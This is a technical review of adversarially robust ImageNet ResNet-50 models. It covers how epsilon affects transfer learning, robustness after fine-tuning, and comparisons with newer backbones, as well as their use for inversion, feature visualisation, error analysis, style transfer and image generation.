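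Robust backbones also did better in object detection and segmentation, though the evidence is weaker than for classification. Salman and colleagues put ResNet-50 backbones into Detectron2, a widely used detection package, and trained on the Pascal VOC and COCO datasets with default settings. The best robust backbone beat the standard one on every task. However, the standard one was PyTorch's ResNet-50, which does worse in Detectron2 than the original ResNet weights that the package's developers tuned it for. The best robust backbone still beat those original weights on VOC detection and COCO segmentation, but scored 0.07 points lower on COCO detection.

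### Choosing epsilon

The best epsilon depends heavily on the dataset. These are the accuracies for a frozen ResNet-50 at six of the ten training epsilons:

| Dataset | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 85.35 | 91.10 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 94.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 65.61 | 74.18 | 77.14 | 79.43 | 78.20 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 38.79 | 41.64 | 41.83 | 39.32 | 37.65 |
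| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 90.54 | 91.04 | 91.07 | 87.43 | 84.35 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 49.19 | 47.48 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 30.95 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.05 | 89.57 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 76.69 |

Starting from the epsilon-3 model instead of the standard one raises accuracy by 15 points on CIFAR-10 but lowers it by 11 points on bird species classification. The best epsilon for bird species is 0.1, which gains less than one point over the standard model. The well-known epsilon-3 model is therefore likely to be a poor choice for tasks that require fine distinctions.

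Salman and colleagues explain the difference by how much fine detail a task requires. If two classes differ only in the value of one pixel, by an amount $\delta<\varepsilon$, a robust network has learned to ignore that difference, and its features may not separate the classes. Bird species can differ in small markings, but CIFAR images are so small that after enlargement each original pixel covers many new ones, so any difference between classes becomes a large perturbation.

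To test this, they shrank the images in all twelve datasets to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged them again. The frozen ResNet-50 then did best at an epsilon of 1 or more on every dataset. On Birdsnap, accuracy rose from 13.85% for the standard model to 23.08% at an epsilon of 1, and on Pets it rose from 53.98% to 70.16%.

This fits the explanation, but the paper acknowledges that resolution is only a rough proxy for detail. Shrinking also blurs the images, and the standard network may perform poorly on blurry images because it was trained on sharp photographs. Full fine-tuning lets it adapt, and the advantage of the best robust ResNet-50 on the shrunken images then drops to 0.3 points on Birdsnap and 1.4 on Pets. This suggests that blur accounts for at least part of the effect.

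A sensible search would start with ε values of 1 and 3 for small or blurry images, and between 0 and 0.25 for sharp images with fine distinctions between classes. The choice of norm seems to matter less than ε. On CIFAR-10, the best frozen Linf ResNet-50 (ε = 8/255) reaches 93.68%, about a point below the best L2 model, but the standard ResNet-50 also scores about 1.5 points lower in the Linf experiment than in the L2 one.

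### When training images are scarce

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time with the library models. They compared the three robust ImageNet ResNet-50s with the standard one on six datasets, training on between 100 images and the full training set. They retrained the output layer plus zero, one, three or nine of the network's last blocks (each block has three convolutional layers), and got the best results with one or three.

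The table shows some of their results with three retrained blocks. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and the last column is for a network trained only on the new dataset.

| Dataset and training images | Standard | Robust, L2 3 | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 48.49 | 51.89 | 12.29 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,600 | 79.74 | 83.76 | 30.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 95.36 | 95.86 | 94.08 |
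| SVHN, 100 | 23.50 | 37.90 | 19.14 |
| SVHN, 1,600 | 62.14 | 77.84 | 19.60 |
| SVHN, 73,257 | 95.33 | 96.02 | 96.53 |

The robust backbone helps most when data are scarce and the new images look least like ImageNet photographs. On the full SVHN dataset and two sets of handwritten characters, training from scratch beats starting from either backbone.

All six datasets have small images that Utrera and colleagues had to enlarge. According to Salman and colleagues, these conditions favour a large epsilon, so the study confirms the CIFAR result but does not show whether it extends to the bird and aircraft datasets.

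An earlier paper, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019), had found the opposite. It transferred a robust ImageNet model to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and got lower clean accuracy than with a standard model. Utrera and colleagues point out that this robust model was a Linf model, whereas their best was an L2 model. That can't be the whole explanation, because their Linf model at 4/255 also beat the standard one on both datasets with the full training sets, and so did all of Salman and colleagues' Linf ResNet-50s.

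It is still unclear why robust features transfer well. One proposal is that they are closer to what people see, since images reconstructed from them are recognisable. Utrera and colleagues also found that training on ImageNet with random noise instead of adversarial perturbations improved transfer to all six datasets, though by less than adversarial training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to ignore small changes of any kind.

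### Keeping robustness on the new task

These gains do not show that the adapted network resists attack. Salman and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning does not train the network to stay robust.

How much robustness survives depends on how much of the network you retrain. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layers of robust CIFAR networks on unmodified images, and the networks stayed robust. *CARTL* (2021) describes the same experiment with transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. Retraining only the output layer gave poor accuracy, and retraining the last few layers improved both accuracy and robustness. Retraining more layers raised accuracy further but reduced robustness to almost nothing. Retraining the whole network, which gives the best clean accuracy, is therefore unsuitable if you need robustness.

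The usual remedy is adversarial training on the new task as well. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, show how much the backbone still adds to robustness. They trained a Faster R-CNN detector adversarially on Pascal VOC and attacked it with a Linf epsilon of 8/255. They measured AP50, an average precision that counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

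| Backbone and training | Clean AP50 | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary training | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Standard, adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, same optimiser and learning rate | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, tuned recipe | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The tuned recipe uses the AdamW optimiser and gives the backbone a tenth of the detector's learning rate. With AdamW at the full rate, the score under attack drops to 21.2, so careless fine-tuning can remove most of the backbone's advantage even during adversarial training.

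Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, likewise found that methods that update only a few weights work poorly from a standard backbone, even with adversarial training. With a robust backbone, adversarially training just the output layer sometimes beat full fine-tuning. They recommend training the output layer this way first, then adversarially fine-tuning from those weights. The extra training time may be modest. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), replacing PGD with a single-step attack during fine-tuning cut training time to a quarter and reduced robustness by an average of 0.39% at an epsilon of 4/255 and 1.39% at 8/255.

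In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) fine-tuned four of the transfer ResNet-50s (epsilons 0.1, 1, 3 and 5) on clean images for detection and segmentation, then tested them on 15 kinds of image corruption, including blur, noise and bad weather. They conclude that adversarial pretraining doesn't help, but their results are mixed. The more robust models lost a smaller share of their scores to corruption than the epsilon-0.1 model did, but they started from lower clean scores. In the paper's other experiments, an ordinary Swin Transformer kept more of its score than ResNet-50s trained specifically to withstand corruption, so changing the architecture may be the better option.

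### Compared with newer backbones

The 2020 experiments compared networks all pretrained on the same ImageNet images, so they don't show that a robust ResNet beats a modern backbone pretrained on far more data.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the broadest recent test, a benchmark of 40 backbones on six small datasets. One backbone is the library's robust ResNet-50, and four others are newer robust networks. All training on the new task was adversarial, and the tests covered clean images, three kinds of attack and common corruptions. Robust backbones took the top three places when training lasted only five epochs, and also when only the output layer was trained. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best robust backbone came ninth, and a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, came first after ordinary pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22k.

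The winner after 50 epochs averaged about 66% over all datasets and tests, compared with roughly 41% for the winner after five epochs and 43% for the best retrained output layer. If you can train for 50 epochs, a large standard backbone looks like the better choice. Robust pretraining's high rankings may be due to the newer robust networks, so they don't show that the old ResNet-50 does well.

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarially fine-tuning a standard backbone often works poorly, even at small epsilons, because the network starts learning the new task only late in training. Changing epsilon on a schedule during fine-tuning largely fixed this.

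When a task calls for a robust backbone, newer ones are better. Li and colleagues compared a robust ResNet-50 with a robust ConvNeXt of similar size in the same detector on COCO. The ConvNeXt raised AP50 under attack from 25.5 to 32.4 and clean AP50 from 49.3 to 55.4. The MadryLab transfer models remain useful for controlled comparisons because few other collections vary epsilon while keeping the architecture and training recipe fixed. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) used seven of their architectures for such comparisons and trained its additional ImageNet networks with the same recipe.

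## Using a robust model to show features, compare images and generate them

You can also keep a robust model's weights fixed and change the input image by gradient steps, as PGD does, but towards a goal you choose instead of a wrong answer. With a robust model, the resulting image usually contains something a person can recognise. Depending on the goal, it can show what the model has encoded about a photograph, what a single feature responds to, or a new example of a class.

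### Three goals for the same procedure

Let $R(x)$ be the representation of image $x$, which in a ResNet-50 is a list of 2,048 activations. *Inversion* looks for an image whose representation matches that of a target image:

$$\min_{x}\;\|R(x)-R(x_{\text{target}})\|_2$$

*Feature visualisation* makes one activation, number $i$, as large as possible:

$$\max_{x}\;R(x)_i$$

*Class-score generation* starts from an image $x_0$ and lowers the classification loss $L$ for a chosen class $y$, without moving further than a set distance:

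$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;L(x,y)$$

These are the settings that Engstrom and colleagues used for the first two and Santurkar and colleagues for the third:

| Use | Largest L2 distance from the start | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Feature visualisation | 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| Generation, ImageNet | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| Generation, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |

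Two ImageNet-sized images can't be more than about 388 apart, so a limit of 1,000 has no effect, but the limit of 40 does. A change of 40 is 13 times the epsilon used in training and, if spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by about 26 brightness levels.

The loop below uses the `net` object from the loading example to invert a representation. `start` and `target` are batches of images on the GPU with values between 0 and 1.

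```
def rep(x):
    (_, r), _ = net(x, with_latent=True, fake_relu=True)
    return r

with torch.no_grad():
    goal = rep(target)
x = start.clone()
for _ in range(10000):
    x.requires_grad_(True)
    loss = (rep(x) - goal).norm(dim=1).sum()
    g, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)
    g = g / (g.flatten(1).norm(dim=1).view(-1, 1, 1, 1) + 1e-10)
    x = (x - g).detach().clamp(0, 1)
```

For feature visualisation, the loss changes to `-rep(x)[:, i].sum()` and the optimisation runs for 200 steps. `fake_relu=True` is important here because an activation that is zero for the starting image would otherwise have no gradient.

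### Inversion and feature visualisation

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same inversion on a standard and a robust ResNet-50. With the standard network, the optimised image matched the target's representation but often still looked like the image it started from. The robust network produced an image that looked like the target, whether it started as another photograph or as random noise. This also worked for targets from classes that weren't in the training data. The match is only approximate, because the representation's 2,048 numbers can't record all 150,528 input values.

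The standard network gives poor pictures because its representation reacts strongly to pixel patterns too faint for people to see. These patterns change the representation most for a given amount of change to the image, so gradient steps use them first and reach the goal without any visible change. Adversarial training penalises this sensitivity, so the optimiser has to make large, visible changes instead. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the image could move from its starting point, a small distance was enough to closely match the target's representation on the standard network, but the robust network needed a limit far above the training epsilon.

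This explanation is incomplete. Training only directly controls what happens within a distance of about 3, but these images move much further, and it's still unclear why the gradients remain useful that far out. *MAGIC* (Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues, 2023), a paper on image editing, mentions two competing proposals: that robust networks learn more high-level features, and that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the set of natural images.

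Inversion can also blend two photographs. Engstrom and colleagues averaged the photographs' representations with different weights and inverted each average. The resulting images changed plausibly from one photograph to the other, without the double exposure that comes from averaging pixels.

In feature visualisation, maximising the same activation from different starting images produced the same kind of pattern, which also appeared in the test photographs where that activation was highest. Stopping the optimisation early adds a feature to a photograph while preserving the rest. Engstrom and colleagues added features such as stripes or red limbs to animals this way, stopping once the chosen activation exceeded all the others.

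People can get more attractive visualisations from standard networks by adding constraints, such as randomly shifting and rotating the image between steps. But then it's hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraints. A robust network doesn't need these constraints, which is probably its main advantage for this kind of work.

Most of this evidence is pictures from the nine-class networks, but the appendix has similar pictures from the full-ImageNet network, which is probably the library's L2 epsilon-3 model.

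### Using robust features to explain another network's errors

The network that supplies the features doesn't have to be the one you want to understand. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, used a robust ResNet-50 (L2, epsilon 3) to describe the mistakes of a standard one. Their description fits both released files with those settings. The method, called Barlow, works like this:

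1. Group the images by their true class, or by the class that the inspected network predicts.
2. Run them through the robust network and record its representation for each image.
3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the inspected network was wrong.
4. Train a small decision tree on those features to find groups of images with many errors.
5. Display each feature in the tree using the photographs that activate it most, heatmaps of where it is active, and versions of the photographs altered to increase it.

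The last kind of picture, which they call a *feature attack*, uses 500 gradient steps of size 1 and a distance limit of 500.

For purses, the standard network's overall error rate was 30.9% on the training images. The analysis used the training set because it has about 1,300 images per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. One feature seemed to respond to buckles. When its activation was low, the error rate was 41.8%, and those images accounted for 64% of the errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the remaining purses, roughly half as high. This is a correlation, so someone still has to decide whether the missing buckle caused the error.

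A single feature isn't always enough to find a substantial cluster of errors. With images grouped by true class, a tree with one split found such a cluster for 60% of the classes, and allowing up to three splits in a row raised this to 90%. A cluster counted as substantial if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the class average and it contained more than 20% of the class's errors.

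Singla and colleagues had 312 crowd workers describe 1,200 visualisations. For more than 800 of them, the average ratings for ease and confidence were above 3. About 43% of the answers chose only the heatmaps as most useful, 18% chose only the feature attacks (images made using gradients), and 32% chose both. The feature attacks therefore helped, but less than the heatmaps, which need no image optimisation. The workers saw only robust features, so the ratings don't show how much harder standard features would have been to describe.

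In a second study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each inspected two groups of errors. All could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could in both. The first group always came from a set that the crowd workers had found easy, so the results may somewhat overstate how well practitioners can describe the features. Participants made practical suggestions, most often to collect more varied training images.

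### How far to trust the pictures

A recognisable picture can still give a false idea of what a feature does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) changed networks so that their feature visualisations were misleading while their behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. They tested two methods on the transfer ResNet-50 trained at a Linf epsilon of 4/255.

The first method adds a detector that distinguishes photographs from images made by feature visualisation. If a feature responds to feathers, the altered network passes on its activation for photographs but substitutes a doughnut feature's activation for synthetic images. Visualising the altered feature then produces a doughnut, although the feature still responds to feathers in photographs. The method works whenever the detector is reliable. Geirhos and colleagues trained their detector on visualisations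 from a standard Inception-V1 network, and without retraining it was 99.19% accurate on visualisations from the robust ResNet-50.

The second method adds units that stay inactive on most photographs but respond to the extreme activations that visualisation produces. It made all the visualisations in a layer of the robust network look nearly identical. The robust network was slightly harder to manipulate than the standard ResNet-50, because some photographs activated its features more strongly than the visualisations did. Its clean accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%, while the standard network's didn't change.

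Both methods require someone to alter the network. They are a reason to distrust visualisations of a model from an unknown source, but they don't show that the original checkpoint's visualisations are wrong. Another experiment raises doubts about unaltered networks too. In the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, the activations for visualisations of a class differed from those for real photographs of that class about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. Geirhos and colleagues didn't repeat this test on the robust ResNet-50, so it isn't known whether robust training helps.

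A visualisation shows where a feature's activation is highest, but many functions have their maximum at the same point, so you can't work out from it how the feature responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, even knowing both the highest and lowest points isn't enough to do this. A strict limit on how fast the activation can change would help somewhat. Activations tend to change more slowly in robust networks, but adversarial training doesn't guarantee a useful limit.

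They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always looking at real images as well. Barlow already includes real images by showing the most activating photographs beside the altered ones.

### Style transfer and visual similarity

Neural style transfer repaints one image in the style of another. It changes the image by gradient steps until its activations match those of a content image in one layer and those of a style image in several layers. The method works well with VGG, an older network, but normally fails with a ResNet. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) replaced a standard ResNet-50's weights with robust ones released by Engstrom and colleagues and got much better results. The weights were from 2019, since the transfer models came out a year later, but Nakano doesn't name the exact file.

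The robust ResNet's pictures looked as good as VGG-19's at first glance, but they were slightly noisier and had visible artefacts, especially when the process started from random noise. Nakano searched over settings for each image and picked the best output by hand, so the comparison uses good results rather than typical ones.

In a reply published with the article, the MIT group found that the network used for style matters much more than the one used for content, for which even a standard ResNet works. They measured the robustness of a layer $f$ as

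$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'}\|f(x')-f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

where $x'$ is a slightly changed version of $x_1$. A low value means that small changes move the activations little, compared with the usual difference between two images. By this measure, VGG's first few layers are almost as robust as the robust ResNet's, which may explain why VGG works. With the robust ResNet, even the last layer alone transfers some style. If VGG already does what you need, the robust ResNet is unlikely to improve on it.

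If robust representations resemble human perception, people should recognise images that have been matched to them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* by asking people to classify *model metamers*, images optimised to produce the same activations as a reference image in a chosen layer. Making a metamer is therefore a form of inversion. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), metamers from early layers were somewhat recognisable, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them with near-chance accuracy. Adversarial training improved recognition more than the other methods tested, but a gap remained. Mądry is a co-author of the 2023 paper, but this alone doesn't show that its robust networks were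 the released ones.

It may be possible to get recognisable metamers without robust training. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated metamers by matching several networks at once, switching between them every ten steps. For late layers, a group of standard convolutional networks and a group of robust networks both produced recognisable metamers, and the robust group's were especially clear. "Recognisable" here means that classifiers gave the metamer and the reference the same label, which is weaker evidence than human judgements. The robust group included a ResNet-18 from a public repository, possibly one of the transfer models.

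You can also use the distance between two representations to measure how similar the images look. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that robust representations suit this purpose, but they didn't compare the distances with human ratings. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) compared newer networks with people in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. In their test, people and networks choose which of two images is more like a third. One version of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, matched people's choices 85.1% of the time on the NIGHTS dataset. After adversarial fine-tuning at a Linf epsilon of 4/255, it matched them 91.1% of the time. Under attack at the same epsilon, agreement was 0% before fine-tuning and 71.8% after.

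This supports the general idea that robustness makes a network better at measuring similarity, but it doesn't show how well the MadryLab ResNets would do. For a new project that needs a similarity measure, the robust CLIP models are the safer choice because they have been tested on this task.

### Generating images of a class

Santurkar and colleagues needed varied starting points to generate varied images, because gradient steps from the same start always lead to the same result. For each class, they calculated the mean and covariance of its training images and drew random seeds from a normal distribution with those values. The covariance measures how pixel values vary together. The covariance matrix for full-sized images would have more than 22 billion entries, so they first shrank the images to 56 by 56 pixels and later enlarged the seeds. A seed has roughly the right colours for its class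 but no clear object. The 60 gradient steps then add the details that the classifier associates with the class.

They scored 50,000 generated images, with equal numbers from each class, using two measures based on a separate classifier called Inception. The first is the Inception Score (higher is better):

$$\text{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)\big]\Big)$$

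Here $p(c\mid x)$ is Inception's prediction for one generated image, $p(c)$ is its average prediction over all the generated images, and KL measures how different the two are. The score is high when Inception assigns a high probability to one class for each image and the images cover many classes. The score does not compare the generated images with real ones.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) does make that comparison. It uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of Inception's internal features for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images:

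$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The table compares the robust classifier with BigGAN, then a leading image generator.

| Measure | Robust classifier | BigGAN | Real training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception Score | 259.0 | 233.1 | 331.9 |
| ImageNet, FID | 36.0 | 7.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, Inception Score | 7.5 | 9.22 | 11.2 |

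The two ImageNet measures rank the methods differently, and Santurkar and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Their images are essentially adversarial examples, because the procedure optimises them to make one classifier confident, and such changes often make other classifiers confident too. That raises the Inception Score even if the images aren't more realistic. BigGAN was trained to make images that a second network couldn't distinguish from real ones, which tends to lower the FID. The FID is therefore the fairer measure here, and BigGAN's was much better. The comparison isn't exact, because BigGAN's images were slightly larger (256 pixels wide instead of 224).

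You may not get the same scores from the released ImageNet file, since Santurkar and colleagues' own network was much less accurate.

The same procedure can edit existing images. Santurkar and colleagues filled in damaged areas by maximising the score of the correct class while penalising changes elsewhere. They added features such as grass to part of a picture by maximising one activation in the same way. They also turned rough sketches into realistic-looking animals. When they enlarged small images, the signal-to-noise ratio was 21.53 decibels, only slightly higher than the 21.30 for ordinary bicubic enlargement.

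These edits depend on what the classifier has learned. An L2 model trained only on horses and zebras turned horses into zebras with convincing stripes. A Linf model trained on the same images had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky, and its edits failed.

### Later work on generation

Rouhsedaghat and colleagues used a much less robust network. Their method, MAGIC, moves or reshapes an object in a photograph to fit an outline that the user draws. It uses a ResNet-50 with an L2 epsilon of only 0.05, which they took from Salman and colleagues' public implementation. This is most likely one of the released transfer models, since they include one with these settings.

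MAGIC uses a network trained with an epsilon of 0.05, which gives almost no protection against attack. The network's gradients still followed the edges of objects better than a standard network's did. At larger epsilons, the generated objects became blurry and lost detail. The small epsilon also preserves clean accuracy, which MAGIC needs because it relies on the network to identify the object. The evidence for this choice is a set of example pictures, not a search for the best value.

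Replacing the standard network in an earlier method with the epsilon-0.05 one lowered the FID from 75.9 to 61.0 for objects but raised it from 79.1 to 82.1 for scenes. The complete method, MAGIC, scored 30.8 and 41.4, so much of the improvement came from its other parts, which include a network that compares small patches with the original photograph and another that enforces the outline. In a survey of 120 people, 55% of the choices for objects and 87% for scenes favoured MAGIC over a competing method, even though the survey left out the competitor's worst failures.

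The best epsilon for generation therefore seems to depend on what else guides the image. Santurkar and colleagues used only the classifier, trained with an epsilon of 3, while MAGIC has several other constraints and needs only slightly better gradients.

Diffusion models turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many steps, and a classifier's gradients can steer them towards a class. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, found that a robust classifier steers slightly better than a standard one. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, the FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with a standard classifier and 2.85 with a robust one. People also preferred the images made with the robust classifier.

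They had to train that classifier themselves. During diffusion, the classifier receives partly noisy images and needs the noise level as an input, which the MadryLab checkpoints don't accept. Using one of them unchanged to guide diffusion would therefore be a different, untested method.
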